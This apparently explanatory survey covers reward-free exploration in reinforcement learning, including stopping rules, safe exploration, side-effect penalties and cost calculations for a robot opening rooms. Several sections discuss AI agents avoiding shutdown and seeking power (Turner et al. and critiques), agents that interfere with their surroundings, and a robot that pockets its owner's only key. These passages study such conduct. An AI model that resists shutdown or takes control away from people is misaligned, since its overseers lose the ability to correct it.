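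In simulation, URSA's skills covered four times as many combinations of joint angles as two comparison methods. When the researchers disabled joints or whole legs, so that the robot had to find a gait that still worked, URSA did best in five of nine simulated cases and three of five real ones, though the real cases were judged on only two runs each. URSA had more guidance than a pure explorer because it was rewarded for moving forward. A person also had to carry the robot back whenever it left its training area. Because the critic has to learn which movements lead to a fall, it can't rule out falls during training. Grillotti and colleagues suggest that a robot might learn its safety boundaries from data instead of receiving them from a designer, but leave this to future work.

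## When exploration stops, and what abilities it leaves

Each episode of exploration risks an accident, so an owner needs to know whether an agent without a task ever stops exploring. An agent with a known task stops once nothing it could learn would change its decisions. An agent without a task has no such decisions to check, but it can calculate how wrong its predictions might be and stop when the possible error is small enough.

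### A rule for stopping

Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, built an explorer on this idea, adapting an algorithm that Claude-Nicolas Fiechter published in 1994 for a single known task. For every action a in every state s at every step h, the agent keeps an upper bound E on its own error. The bound limits how far its estimate of the reward still to come can be from the truth, for any policy and any reward function:

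Eₕ(s, a) = (H − h) × √(2β/n) + the average, over next states s′, of the largest Eₕ₊₁(s′, b)

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and β grows only with the logarithm of n. The first term accounts for mistakes about where the action leads, which can lose at most H − h, the most reward the remaining steps can bring. The second term adds the errors that may follow later in the episode. E is 0 at the last step because no further move depends on where the action leads.

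In each episode, the agent takes the action with the largest error bound at every step. It stops exploring when the largest bound at the initial state is at most ε/2. The predicted value of every policy is then within ε/2 of its true value, so a policy planned from these predictions has a value within ε of the optimum.

The agent is certain to stop exploring eventually. As long as it continues, the uncertainties it meets in each episode must add up to at least a fixed amount, so their total over T episodes grows at least in proportion to T. But each uncertainty shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited that state-action pair, so the total can grow only about as fast as √T, ignoring logarithms. These two bounds contradict each other when T is large.

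The rule is cautious. With ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the robot in the four rooms can stop only after roughly a million episodes, although 50 were enough to estimate the cellar task's value at 0.74 instead of 0.72. The designer has to choose ε, and at ε = 0 the agent would never stop, because the bounds shrink without reaching zero. If someone moves a wall after the robot has finished, its bounds no longer hold, and the rule won't restart exploration.

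Kaufmann and colleagues compared this explorer with a similar one that had access to the reward. Both started in the middle of a row of 31 states, with the only reward at the right-hand end. The reward-free explorer covered the whole row, while the other concentrated on the rewarded half and could stop much sooner.

Some intrinsic rewards give an agent no such stopping point. A reward for surprise, for example, never runs out in front of the noisy TV. The bound E would fall steadily as the agent watched the same screen, because it measures only what the agent doesn't yet know about the odds.

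### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a negative result about agents that do have a reward. Their agent acts in a single run and is never reset. Its environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including one whose rules change on the thousandth day. The agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could still get from its current position. This standard is lenient, since an agent stuck in a pit meets it if no agent could do better from inside the pit.

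The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that yields close to the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, eventually either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what the paper calls "incapacitated".

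The proof rests on showing that such an agent must try everything again and again. Suppose a robot pulls a lever 1,000 times, gets nothing and never pulls it again. Everything it has seen also fits a second environment in which the 1,001st pull would bring the maximum reward for ever. The robot would behave identically there, because it would see the same things, and would miss that reward for the rest of its life. It would then not be asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the assumption that it is optimal in all of them. So it must pull the lever again, and after the next failure the same argument applies. (In a heaven the argument breaks down, because a robot that already gets nearly the maximum loses nothing by ignoring the lever.)

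The lever can be any sequence of actions in a recurring situation that the robot can recognise, such as jumping whenever it is on the roof. If each jump has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 5,000 jumps is 0.7%, and its chance of surviving an endless series is zero. It can avoid destruction only if the opportunities to jump run out. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation because an agent in the real world that can no longer find any way to destroy itself must have lost most of its other abilities too. They mention that, as mental hospitals know, even a pen gives a patient the ability to destroy themselves.

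Three known agents explore ever more rarely as their uncertainty falls, but all three are still doomed to be destroyed because they never stop exploring entirely. The result also holds for other events, such as a robot burning down a building.

These agents are in danger because they are required to become optimal in every possible environment, not because they lack a task. An agent that only weighs its own beliefs can escape the danger. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always pays 0.5. A second action pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. If rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, trying the second action once at the start is worth about 0.59 and never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent should try it. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the date never comes is 102 in 103.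 Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops for good. The date may still come, but Cohen and colleagues consider the agent's choice reasonable.

They also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching, the more often it lets the mentor choose its actions. They prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero and that Mentee's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. In a simulated 10 by 10 grid with hidden traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and the three doomed agents, and it deferred on about 7% of its steps. Mentee can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs, so deferring protects it only from accidents of exploration.

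The theorem does not apply to the reward-free explorer of Kaufmann and colleagues because of the explorer's assumptions. The environment never changes, so 1,000 pulls of a lever are evidence about the next one. The agent also accepts an error of ε and starts each episode afresh. It provably stops after a finite number of episodes, but that guarantee is of little use to someone with only one robot if a single visit to a flooded cellar would ruin the robot.

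### The same data serve a harmful reward

When the explorer stops, it can plan well for every reward function, including harmful ones. If r is a reward function with values between 0 and 1, then 1 − r is too, so a robot that has learned enough to maximise its owner's reward has also learned enough to minimise it.

The theory lets an adversary choose the reward, and in practice anyone who can give the planner a reward function can choose it. The faster the planner, the less warning people get. An agent that uses relabelled records or forward-backward vectors needs only some computation to switch tasks, so bystanders see no practice runs beforehand. A robot that had explored only the workshop, by contrast, would have to explore the cellar before it could do damage there, and someone might notice.

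People can also write bad rewards by mistake. A well-prepared agent will carry out a badly written task as written, whereas a poorly prepared one may fail at it and do little harm.

Limiting harm during exploration doesn't remove this ability. A robot that explored under SWEET's cost limit would have mostly avoided the water, but it could still plan the route to the flooded cellar if someone rewarded it for going there.

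The owner can also use the data to estimate the expected cost of any plan before the robot carries it out. This is possible because the data isn't tied to one reward function, and a cost function has the same mathematical form as a reward function. If ε is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.05 of the true cost. That is accurate enough to reveal a plan that floods the robot in half of its episodes, but not to distinguish a plan that floods it in one episode in fifty from one that never does. The estimate protects the owner only if they have thought of the cost and they decide whether the plan runs.

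Other protections allow for the possibility that the reward itself is wrong. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, review several:

- *Inverse reward design* considers all the reward functions that would have fitted the designer's intentions in the training environment, then acts cautiously wherever they disagree. It keeps the agent away from harmful new situations, but also from beneficial ones.
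- *Quantilization* picks at random from the best-scoring actions instead of always taking the best. If 5 of the 100 best actions are harmful, the agent takes a harmful one 5% of the time, even if the top-scoring action is among them.
- *Human oversight* teaches the agent from demonstrations or feedback. Krakovna and colleagues find it unclear how well an agent can learn from this to avoid side effects.

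Reward-free exploration can't replace these methods, however long it lasts. The robot's records show where the gas valve is and what happens when the robot turns it, but they contain no rewards, so the robot can't learn from them whether the owner would mind.

### Does preparation favour power?

If an agent doesn't know what it will have to do, it seems sensible for it to stay where it could do many things. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, make this precise. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions R, of how well the best policy for each would do from there:

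POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V⋆(s) − R(s)]

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts the current state's reward because the agent has no control over it, and the factor in front turns the total into a kind of average reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. If it can stay in either of two connected rooms, it will choose the better one, and its power is 2/3. With nine such rooms, its power is 9/10.

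The paper's main results concern which actions are best for most reward functions. Suppose a robot can switch itself off or go through a door and stay in either of two rooms, and the three outcomes give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step in some order. Being off is best in only two of the six possible orders. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one action keeps open a copy of all the options that another does, then for any set of reward values, the first action is best in at least as many arrangements of those values as the second. Because shutdown usually leaves an agent with a single state, avoiding it is best in most arrangements when the agent maximises its long-run average reward. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the minimum share from half to three-quarters in the original paper's example. It suggests that perhaps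 only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

These results assume a finite, fully observed environment and an exactly optimal policy. Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to extend beyond these conditions. They also conjecture that agents that value the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

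The theorems apply equally to agents with known and uncertain rewards, so they are not a specific objection to reward-free exploration. While it explores, an agent that seeks coverage tries the off switch as it would any other action, and presses it as often as coverage requires, provided that someone restarts it for the next episode. Without restarts, shutdown would end its data collection, so it would have a reason to stay on. The theorems become relevant once the agent receives a reward and plans for it, because the data it collected let it come close to the optimal policy that they describe.

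### Objections to the power-seeking results

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems give little support to fears that AI will disempower humanity. Power in the theorems means only being well placed to reach one's goals, which might be to save the whales. He adds that finding power useful doesn't mean seeking it by any means, just as he would find money useful for many things but wouldn't rob a bank to get it.

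He also replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it counts sheep in various ways. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem makes entering it the best choice for most arrangements of reward. Either agents really would go there, which gives designers an easy way to make them harmless, or a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting as much the same. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will want, which weakens the argument about shutdown because it relied on counting states.

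Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the reward it has, not on rearrangements of it. That is right, but it is less reassuring for ordinary tasks, because owners rarely attach a reward to the robot being off. If the off state gives no reward and every useful state gives some, the robot does better by staying on until its work is done. This argument doesn't depend on counting rearrangements. It supports a modest claim about avoiding shutdown, but it doesn't show that the robot would seize control of people.

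Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But he proves that one often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals, so the idea often predicts nothing. For example, one can't tell whether a robot would gain more power from a room with tools or a room with a charger without knowing its goals. The idea predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

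The theorems also concern optimal policies, so applying them to trained networks takes a further step. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that includes the original paper, extends the theory to learned policies in a further chapter. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), however, Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, so this inference calls for caution. The theorems therefore fit a small, reward-free agent with a table and an exact planner much better than they fit a neural agent.

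### Future tasks as a reason for restraint

Krakovna and colleagues use nearly the same quantity as Turner and colleagues for the opposite purpose. They want an agent to do its current task without needless damage, and they reason that damage matters because people may want other things done in the same place afterwards. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it. So they add to the task's reward an auxiliary reward for still being able to do unknown future tasks:

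r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach a particular state, and all these tasks have the same probability, F(i). Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps needed to reach that state from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise. β controls the weight of future tasks and is set to the largest value that still lets the agent finish its current task.

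Suppose the robot can be in ten positions and the vase can be intact or broken, which makes 20 states. With γ = 0.99, a goal five steps away is worth 0.95. If every goal is about that far away, a robot with an intact vase can reach all 20 and scores about 0.95β. Once the vase is broken, the ten intact states are out of reach and the score drops to about 0.48β.

An older method rewards the agent only for being able to return to its starting state. This fails when the task requires an irreversible action. For example, once the agent breaks eggs to make an omelette, it loses the whole reward, so the method no longer discourages other irreversible damage, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

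The new reward also had a flaw, which was that it could make the agent interfere. Krakovna and colleagues define interference as departing from a default course of action for some purpose other than the agent's task. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. Once the sushi is eaten, no future task can involve it, so the agent takes a detour to move it off the belt. In the paper's simplest example, with γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless future tasks that need the original state are at least a hundred times rarer than tasks that need the changed one.

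Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive by comparing the agent with an imaginary twin that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. For each future task, the agent is rewarded only once both have reached the goal. If the agent needs n steps and the twin n′, the reward is γ to the power max(n, n′). In the sushi example, the person eats the sushi if the twin does nothing, so the twin can never reach a goal that involves it, and the agent gains nothing by saving it. They prove that, when outcomes are deterministic, no policy collects more of this auxiliary reward than the baseline.

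The experiments tested the idea in small grid worlds. The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per episode. In the coin puzzles, the agent must collect two or three coins and can trap boxes against walls if it takes shortcuts.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
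| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Only the exact version with a baseline avoided side effects everywhere it could run, and the neural version still caused about one side effect per episode in the largest puzzle. The figures also cover only the last 1,000 episodes, after exploration had ended. An agent has to learn which goals a broken vase makes unreachable, and it may break many vases while learning. Krakovna and colleagues treat safe exploration as a separate problem and suggest combining safe exploration methods with methods for avoiding side effects.

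The baseline is hard to choose outside a grid world because "doing nothing" may be dangerous or undefined. Random events are also a problem. If a visitor knocks over the vase one time in ten, the agent shouldn't stop the visitor, but it also shouldn't break the vase itself the other nine times. It would have to compare its effects with what would have happened on that particular occasion. This is possible in a simulator, but it's unclear how to do it elsewhere.

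Comparison with the twin also limits the agent's incentive to seek power. Because the later of the two arrivals counts, the agent can never score better on a future task than the twin would. It therefore gets no auxiliary reward for tools, access or influence beyond what it would have had by default. If the owner would by default switch the robot off at noon, the auxiliary reward gives it no reason to resist, though the reward for its current task still might. However, the measure covers only what the agent could do later, not what people could do. A robot that pockets the owner's only key can still hand it back whenever a task requires, so it loses almost no reward while the owner is locked out.

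## When exploring without a task is worth its cost and risk

Whether a robot should explore beyond its task depends on how likely the task is to change and how many new tasks to expect. It also depends on whether the robot can explore again after a change, how much the delay would matter, and how much harm a first visit to an unfamiliar place can do. Even a likely change is a weak reason to explore early if the robot can safely explore later while nobody is waiting, but an unlikely one may be reason enough if the robot won't get another chance.

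### Ten closed rooms

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a robot works in a building with ten closed rooms, and opening a room for the first time costs 1. Its current task needs an item that is equally likely to be in room A or room B. With probability p, a later task will need an item that is equally likely to be in any of the other eight rooms. Someone will be waiting by then, so each opening will cost 5, including 4 for the delay. The robot remembers what it finds, nothing moves, and going back into an open room is free.

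A task-tied robot opens 1.5 rooms on average, because half the time it finds the item behind the first door. A reward-free robot opens all ten, which adds 8.5 to the cost. If the task then changes, the task-tied robot opens an average of 4.5 of the eight rooms before finding the new item, at a cost of 22.5, while the reward-free robot has already located it. Opening every room therefore has the lower expected cost when p, the probability that the task changes, exceeds 8.5/22.5, or about 38%.

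Now suppose each of the eight rooms carries a 2% risk of damage worth 100, which adds 2 to the average cost of a first opening. Opening every room then costs 24.5 more than the task-tied approach, and a later search costs 4.5 × 7 = 31.5, so the threshold rises to about 78%. The risk per room is the same for both robots, but the reward-free robot always opens all eight, while the task-tied robot opens 4.5 on average, and only if the task changes.

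If all that risk lies in one room, which the owner has marked and closed to both robots, the threshold drops to 34%. The reward-free robot now opens nine rooms, 7.5 more than the task-tied one. A later search opens four rooms on average if the item is in one of the seven permitted rooms. One time in eight the item is in the marked room, so the search opens all seven without finding it, and neither robot can complete the task. Overall, a later search averages 4.375 openings, which cost 21.9, and 7.5/21.9 is 34%. The building is as dangerous as before, so the whole drop from 78% comes from knowing where the danger is and avoiding it. Constrained exploration methods rely on the same kind of knowledge.

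The other factors can also change the answer completely:

| Change to the original example | Opening everything pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Two later tasks, each needing its own item | 29% |
| No later search possible, and a failed task costs 100 | 8.5% |
| No delay cost | never |
| 2% risk of damage in each of the eight rooms | 78% |
| More than 4% risk in each of the eight rooms | never |

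A second task doesn't halve the threshold, because the task-tied robot also remembers what it found during its first search. It opens 5.8 rooms on average to find two items, compared with 4.5 to find one. In the worst-case theory, reward-free exploration saved data only if it replaced about 100 separate explorations, but the rooms are much easier to explore because one look reveals everything inside.

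Without a delay cost, the robot can wait and open only the doors it needs, at the same cost per door. Even if the task is certain to change, opening every door early is worthwhile only once the delay cost reaches about 0.9 per opening. With a risk above 4% per room, eight early visits cost more than 4.5 late ones, so the task-tied approach is better at every p.

The calculation depends on putting a price on the damage. If an accident could kill someone, few owners would accept a 2% risk per room, however likely the task was to change. The owner also has to estimate p. An owner who can say only that a change is "fairly likely" can act confidently on a threshold of 8.5%, but would struggle to use one of 38%. The thresholds also leave out the risk that someone uses what the robot has learned for a harmful task.

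### Curiosity in proportion to later need

The robot doesn't have to choose between opening two rooms and opening ten. Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, work out how curious an agent should be about each thing it might learn if the knowledge is useful only later. In their model, the agent will meet things that reward it if it responds correctly. For each thing k, pₖ is the probability that it will come up, and cₖ is the chance that the agent already knows the right response. This chance rises with the number of past exposures hₖ as 1 − e^(−hₖ). The value of the agent's knowledge is

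V = Σ pₖ × cₖ,

which is its chance of responding correctly to whatever comes next. One more exposure to k raises V at the rate pₖ × e^(−hₖ), and Dubey and Griffiths take this rate as the agent's curiosity about k. It is the probability of needing the thing times a measure of how much the agent still has to learn about it.

If everything is equally likely to come up, the agent should prefer whatever it has met least, because the second factor, e^(−hₖ), falls from 1 with no past exposures to 0.37 after one and 0.14 after two. If the agent is more likely to meet again what it has met often before, pₖ grows with hₖ and curiosity is proportional to hₖ × e^(−hₖ), which is 0 for something entirely new, 0.37 after one exposure and 0.27 after two. The agent should then be most curious about things it partly knows, because it will probably never need the completely unfamiliar ones.

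In *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, a longer version of the work, Dubey and Griffiths add that seeking pure novelty is also rational for an agent that has no information about what it will need, provided it also can't tell which things are easier to learn. A reward-free explorer is in this position. An agent that learns something about its future should change what it is curious about. Their example is a resident of San Francisco, who normally has little reason to look up the weather in Kakamega but would after accepting a job there.

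They tested the idea on people, who each rated their confidence and curiosity about 40 trivia questions. Participants could then reveal any answer by waiting ten seconds, before a quiz on ten of the questions that paid eight cents per correct answer. One group knew that the quiz would favour questions they had felt confident about, while the other knew that every question was equally likely to appear. When every question was equally likely, people mostly revealed the answers they were least sure of. When the quiz favoured familiar questions, they mostly revealed answers they were moderately sure of. In both groups, though, the initial curiosity ratings were highest for questions people felt moderately confident about.

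The analysis covers 220 of 298 participants, because the researchers excluded everyone who revealed almost no answers or almost all of them. Because a paid quiz followed, it is also hard to tell whether participants revealed answers out of curiosity or to prepare for the quiz. Dubey and Griffiths avoid this problem by counting any information seeking as curiosity, whatever its motive.

Their model treats everything the agent could learn as independent and equally rewarding, and it doesn't include sequences of actions. It therefore gives only the benefit of looking. In the ten-room example, the robot would also have to subtract the effort of opening the door and the expected damage.

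### A probability distribution over future tasks

A designer can go further and assign probabilities to whole reward functions, then train the agent to do well on average. Researchers already judge "zero-shot" methods, such as forward-backward representations, by their average score on a set of test tasks. But they usually can't train an agent for that average, because nobody knows which tasks will come. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proves that it is possible for several deliberately vague distributions:

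- *White noise*: the reward in each state is independent of the reward in every other.
- *Smooth rewards*: states that follow one another tend to have similar rewards.
- *Random goals*: all the reward is in one state, or in a few states with random weights.

Designers can also combine reward distributions, because the average over a mixture of distributions is the weighted average of their individual averages. In practice, the agent alternates between training on one kind of reward and training on another.

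The proofs also show what some existing methods assume about future tasks. Successor features, a relative of forward-backward representations, approximate each new reward as closely as possible with a fixed set of features and then follow the best policy for that approximation. Ollivier shows that this gives the best average result if rewards are white noise. VISR, a 2019 method that trains skills an observer can tell apart, comes close to optimising the same average, although it was not designed to maximise performance on later tasks. A designer who uses these methods is therefore assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that the reward in one room is unrelated to the reward in the next. For a robot whose owner cares about whole areas of a building, it would be better to assume smooth rewards.

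An agent trained this way doesn't hedge between tasks that it can't tell apart. As in the forward-backward method, all rewards with the same short vector get the same policy. Ollivier proves that the best policy for a vector is the optimal one for the average of those rewards. Suppose the robot can visit only one room, and the same vector represents a task that gives a reward of 1 in room C and another that gives a reward of 1 in room D. If 60% of the cases are the C task, the average reward is 0.6 in C and 0.4 in D, so the robot always goes to C and fails every D task. Training that also penalised variation in the results could lead to a different policy.

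The method also doesn't determine where the robot should explore. It starts from existing records and draws its random goals from them, so a room the robot never opened can't be a goal. It also assumes that the owner fully specifies the reward when the task arrives, so the agent has no reason to investigate what the owner wants. Ollivier adds that the agent may learn features that are too narrow with white-noise or smooth rewards alone.

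*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses a distribution over rewards to make an agent investigate. The agent learns from demonstrations by an expert who knows more than it does. In one test, the expert goes straight to a room with treasure, while the agent has to listen first to find out where the treasure is. The demonstrations contain no listening, so the agent can't learn from them that listening is worthwhile. The researchers therefore gave it a distribution over the unknown part of the reward, with values between −100 and 10 to reflect how bad it would be to fail. The agent learned the best policy for each distribution they supplied. But they call the bounds arbitrary, and other bounds could make the agent listen more or less.

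Chen and colleagues tested a narrower distribution in neural agents, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known objectives and every set of weights is equally likely. For a simulated four-legged robot, the objectives were speed in two directions and low energy use. The agent's average score over all weights was 3,930 when it drew its practice vectors from this distribution and 1,450 when it drew them at random, as in the original forward-backward method. Other runs of the full method scored 3,430 and 3,770, so the difference between the two ways of drawing vectors is far larger than the variation between runs.

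The agent needed little variety in training. When Chen and colleagues trained it only on each objective alone and on all objectives weighted equally, it did almost as well over the full range of weights, while the two strongest competitors became clearly worse. These results still don't isolate the benefit of better exploration, because the vectors determine both how the robot behaves while gathering data and what it practises afterwards. The agent also relied on the real rewards for each objective. Its score fell to 1,270 when one part of the training instead used rewards that the agent computed for itself.

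### A finite list of tasks

An owner who can't give probabilities may still be able to list the possible tasks. If the later item can only be in room C, D or E, opening those three rooms early costs 3 and saves a search that would cost 10, so preparation is worthwhile when p exceeds 30%. With a 2% risk in each room, the threshold rises to 9/14, or 64%, compared with 78% for opening every room. The robot also stays out of the other five rooms.

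The data needed grows slowly as the list of tasks gets longer. Zhang and colleagues prove that it must grow with the logarithm of the number of tasks N when the agent sees only sampled rewards. Suppose the robot has tried an action 100 times, and for each task the action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its estimate of the average reward for one task is typically off by 0.05. Among a thousand unrelated tasks, the worst estimate is off by about 0.17, and among a million by about 0.25, because some task will have had an unlucky run. Keeping the worst error fixed takes a number of tries proportional to log N, so no number of tries is enough for an unlimited list. An agent that receives the reward functions themselves does not have this problem.

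A list of possible tasks covers only those the owner foresaw. If the robot opened only rooms C, D and E, it has no data about room F. Zhang and colleagues' UCBZero algorithm avoids this problem by exploring without being given the tasks. They prove that its visits to every state and action it can reach grow in proportion to the number of episodes, so it also collects data for tasks that nobody listed. But the guaranteed number of visits is proportional to the square of the highest probability, under any policy, of reaching the state in an episode. If even the best policy reaches a state in only one episode in ten, the guarantee is a hundredth of that for a state it always reaches. UCBZero also doesn't keep the robot out of dangerous rooms, because it explores everywhere it can reach.

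### A budget for general exploration

A robot can also work on its known task and explore a limited amount in places the task doesn't need. In the ten-room example, we can calculate the right amount. Opening a room early costs 1, and it saves 5 if the task changes and the later search would have reached that room. If the search takes the eight rooms in a fixed order, it always reaches the first, reaches the second seven times in eight, and reaches the last one time in eight.

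| Room in the search order | Chance that a later search reaches it | Opening it early pays when p exceeds | The same, with a 2% risk in each room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 43% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 23% | 49% |
| 3 | 75% | 27% | 57% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 32% | 69% |
| 5 | 50% | 40% | 86% |
| 6 | 37.5% | 53% | never |
| 7 | 25% | 80% | never |
| 8 | 12.5% | never | never |

When p is 38%, opening everything and opening nothing extra both cost 8.5. The best budget is four rooms, which cost 4 to open and leave a search that costs 2.4 on average, for a total of 6.4. The eighth room is never worth opening early, even if the task is certain to change, because the search would rarely get that far.

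Yarats and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. A learner whose data was only one-quarter exploratory did nearly as well on new tasks as one whose data was entirely exploratory. However, the mixed data came from separate robots, so it provides little evidence about how one robot should divide its time.

Someone has to set the budget, and the right size depends on p. The budget also limits how much the robot explores, but not where. A robot following an intrinsic reward might open the four most surprising rooms instead of the four most likely to matter, or spend the whole budget in front of a noisy screen. A budget doesn't cap the harm either, because opening even one bad room can do serious harm.

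### Asking people what they will want

An agent can ask a person what they want instead of preparing for every possible task. In active reward learning, the agent chooses questions, such as which of two outcomes the person prefers, and favours those whose answers would most improve its plan. This applies the value of information to the person's wishes instead of the building.

Suppose the owner of the ten rooms is certain to change the task. Without any hint about where the new item is, the robot's best plan is to open seven of the eight rooms early, for a total expected cost of 7.6. If the owner can say which room it will be, the robot opens only that room, at a cost of 1. The answer saves 6.6, so asking is worthwhile even if the question takes as much of the owner's time as six openings take of the robot's.

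The value of the owner's answer falls quickly if the owner often names the wrong room. Suppose the owner is right only 60% of the time, and the other seven rooms are equally likely otherwise. The robot should then open the named room and four others as a precaution, which brings its expected cost to 6.7 and makes the answer worth only 0.9. An answer that is always correct also makes the robot safer because it can leave the other seven doors shut, but with the 60% answer it still opens four of them.

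People may also have to answer many questions before the agent learns what they want, as they did for Hussonnois and colleagues' agent. Those questions were about behaviour that people could watch. But an owner can't say whether they will want something from a room nobody has opened, so the agent may have to explore a little before it can ask anything useful.

*Reinforcement Learning without Explicit Rewards* (Zhang, 2026) argues against relying on a single learned reward, on the grounds that compressing preferences and demonstrations into one function is neither efficient nor faithful to what people meant. When rewards vary across tasks, Zhang proposes letting the agent explore broadly without a reward, then adapting the agent lightly to each goal in a way that tolerates errors in the stated reward. The statement outlines a research programme and contains no experiments comparing it with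 asking. In the ten-room example, broad exploration helps when the owner forecasts badly, but a good forecast makes most of it unnecessary.

### Exploring again under supervision

A task-tied robot can also skip general exploration and start exploring again whenever the task changes, with a person approving or watching each first visit. At a p of 38%, it makes an average of 1.7 first visits to the eight rooms, while a reward-free robot makes eight. The supervisor has fewer visits to approve or watch, and the robot enters only rooms that may matter for the new task.

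Supervision can also favour early exploration. Suppose a supervisor adds 1 to the cost of each opening and prevents nine in ten accidents in the version with a 2% risk. A late opening then costs 6.2 instead of 7, and an early one costs 2.2 instead of 3. The reward-free robot gains more from supervision because it makes more first visits, so the threshold for opening everything falls from 78% to 65%. Below 65%, late exploration is still better because the robot opens fewer rooms.

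Parts of this design have worked in simulation, such as the mentor of Cohen and colleagues and the rescuing guide of Yang and colleagues. The guide stepped in only after a first accident. If an accident could be serious, a human supervisor would have to recognise the hazard and step in before it happened. Someone must also notice when the task or the building has changed.

Exploring again after each task change works best when changes are rare. If tasks change often enough, the robot will eventually open all eight rooms anyway. With a supervisor, opening them as they are needed costs 8 × 6.2 = 49.6, while opening them in advance costs 8 × 2.2 = 17.6, with the same number of dangerous first visits. An owner who expects many changes but can't predict which rooms they will involve would do better to have the supervisor come once, before anyone is waiting.
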